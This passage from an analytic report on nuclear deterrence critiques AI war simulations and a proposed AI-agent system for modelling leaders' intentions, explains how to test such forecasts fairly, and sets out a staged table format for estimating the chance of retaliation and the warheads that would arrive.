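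Some of the numbers also need explaining. An all-out nuclear exchange occurred in 13.7 percent of the runs in which the United States used nuclear weapons first, which is impossible if there were exactly 100 such runs. Keay and Peters write that the United States was roughly 50 percent less likely to win than China in the baseline. By their own figures, China was about 50 percent more likely to win than the United States, which makes the United States about a third less likely to win than China.

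Comparing the Heritage simulations with Payne's shows how much a simulation's design matters. One side or the other started using nuclear weapons in about 20 percent of the Heritage baseline runs and in 95 percent of Payne's games. The scenarios, rules and models were different, and neither number is a forecast.

Simulations like these can still suggest possibilities analysts have overlooked. In some Heritage runs, the United States did better by not immediately answering a Chinese nuclear strike on Guam with one of its own. Human experts could examine whether that makes sense without relying on the percentage of runs in which it worked.

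### Inferring leaders' intentions with AI

Other researchers want to use AI to study the leaders themselves. In *NEURINT in the Age of Generative Agentic AI*, Giordano and Annett (2026) propose a system of AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. One agent would study political speeches, another would model the psychology of leaders, and a third would follow social media. A supervising program would combine their findings.

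The system would build "cognitive digital twins", which are computer models of particular leaders or groups. An analyst could use one to estimate the probabilities of a leader's possible responses to a threat. James Giordano and Elise Annett of the US National Defense University say the aim is better anticipation rather than perfect prediction. They want human analysts to review the results and independent experts to validate the system.

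Their article is a proposal and reports no tests. Some of the older tools that such a system would build on have better evidence behind them. Studies found the scale for coding government behaviour mostly reliable, meaning that the coding was consistent, but consistency does not show that the codes predict what a leader will do next. The National Research Council also warned that governments can publish threatening or soothing statements to mislead readers.

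A fair test would give the system only information from before a decision and compare its forecast with what the leader did. Past crises make poor test cases because a language model's training data may include how they ended. New decisions avoid this problem but take time to collect. If each decision had two equally likely outcomes, random guessing would get at least 14 out of 20 right about 6 percent of the time. Twenty decisions is therefore close to the minimum for a useful test, and few leaders face that many serious crises.

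Even a system that passed would have the same weakness as leaders' past records, because none of the test cases would involve nuclear retaliation. Agreement among the agents would also be weaker evidence if they all used the same language model, because they could all make the same mistake.

### A practical format for the report

An assessment that keeps the stages separate lets a reader see where each judgement comes from. The table is an example for State B on alert. The range for surviving warheads comes from the earlier calculations, and the other ranges are illustrative. The ratings for evidence are what an analyst might reasonably give for a real country:

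| Stage | Range | Quality of evidence | What would change the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads surviving a first strike | 26–74 | Fair for silos, weak for mobile missiles and submarines | Signs that the enemy had tracked a submarine on patrol |
| Leader orders retaliation | 50–99% | Weak | A new leader, or proof that commanders have authority to fire |
| Order reaches the forces | 50–90% | Good for peacetime, weak for war | An exercise without the leader and the main transmitter |
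| Missiles work | 80–90% | Good, from flight tests | A series of failed tests |
| Warheads get past defences | 10–60% | Weak, especially on decoys | Interceptor tests against realistic decoys |
| Command posts keep running | 3–10 days | Fair for fuel and staff, weak for bomb damage | A test with outside power cut off |

The last row covers the part of societal resilience that matters most for retaliation. It limits how long State B can wait before giving an order, so it does not belong in the multiplication. If State B plans to wait longer than its command posts can run, the chance that an order gets through could be much lower than in the table.

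The report should then list the assumptions that affect several stages at once and give the result if each is wrong:

- **The enemy cannot track every submarine.** If it can, about 17 warheads survive instead of the central estimate of 55.
- **State B does not launch on warning.** If it has a 70 percent chance of launching in time, its silos deliver about 36 warheads instead of about one.
- **All the forces depend on the same order.** If submarine commanders can fire without one, the chance of no retaliation falls.
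- **The enemy spares State B's cities.** If it does not, the leader is probably more likely to retaliate, but the command network may suffer more damage.

Multiplying all the lowest figures in the table gives an average of less than one arriving warhead, and multiplying all the highest gives about 36. Both extremes are unlikely unless something links the stages. An analyst should therefore add a few scenarios in which related failures occur together, such as a cyber attack that exposes the mobile missiles and delays the launch order.

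Officials may find all this too long. Participants in the Livermore workshop observed that decision-makers often prefer short, confident numbers, even when these leave out important complications. The report can therefore open with a plain summary: "If the enemy attacked while State B was on alert, the chance of retaliation would be between one in four and nine in ten. On our central assumptions, about 28 warheads would arrive if State B did retaliate."

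The range is wide, but it shows where more work would help. Uncertainty about the enemy's defences has the largest effect on the estimate of how many warheads arrive, changing it by a factor of six. Whether State B retaliates at all depends mainly on its leader and its command network, and the network is easier to test and improve.
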